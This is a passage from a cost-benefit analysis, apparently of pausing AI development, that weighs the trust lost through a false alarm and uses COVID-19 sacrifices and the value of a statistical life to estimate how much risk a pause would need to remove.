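This cost could be large even if the effect on trust is small. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a later danger that would kill everyone unless governments paused, and that the false alarm makes them ten percentage points less likely to do so. With 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each, the expected loss is

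0.001 × 0.1 × $82,000 trillion = $8.2 trillion.

That is about two fifths of the middle total. Both probabilities are invented, and a first pause might instead make a second one easier by leaving behind inspectors and agreements. Bostrom notes that even unsuccessful calls for a pause could bring more money for safety research. Until someone measures the effect, it is better to list it separately, as with the lost lead.

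### The pandemic as a yardstick

Jones uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark for judging whether such costs are large. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of a year's output, mostly by limiting their own activity. At that rate, people would give up a little over 13% of a year's output to avoid a 1% risk of death.

The value of a statistical life gives a much higher figure. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 118% of yearly output per person in the United States.

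The analyst can use either rate to convert the output lost in a mistaken pause into an equivalent risk of death, then add the deaths that the pause causes, which need no conversion. The next table shows how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of death to be worth its gross cost, assuming that people in all countries value safety in proportion to their incomes.

| Case | Output lost, share of a year | Deaths, share of all people | Risk to remove, pandemic rate | Risk to remove, value-of-life rate |
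|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Middle | 4.8% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| High | 154% | 0.6% | 12% | 1.9% |

In the middle case, the world loses about the same share of output as Americans did in the pandemic. A government that used the pandemic rate should then pause if it believed a pause would remove at least a 0.4% risk of everyone dying. If the pause would remove only half of the risk, the total risk would have to be at least 0.8%.

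The comparison is rough. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up, and giving it up didn't remove all of the risk. Some of the output would have been lost anyway, because sick people can't work. The pandemic was also a real danger. The response to it shows what people will sacrifice when they believe a threat is real, but not how they would feel about the same sacrifice after learning that the threat had never existed.
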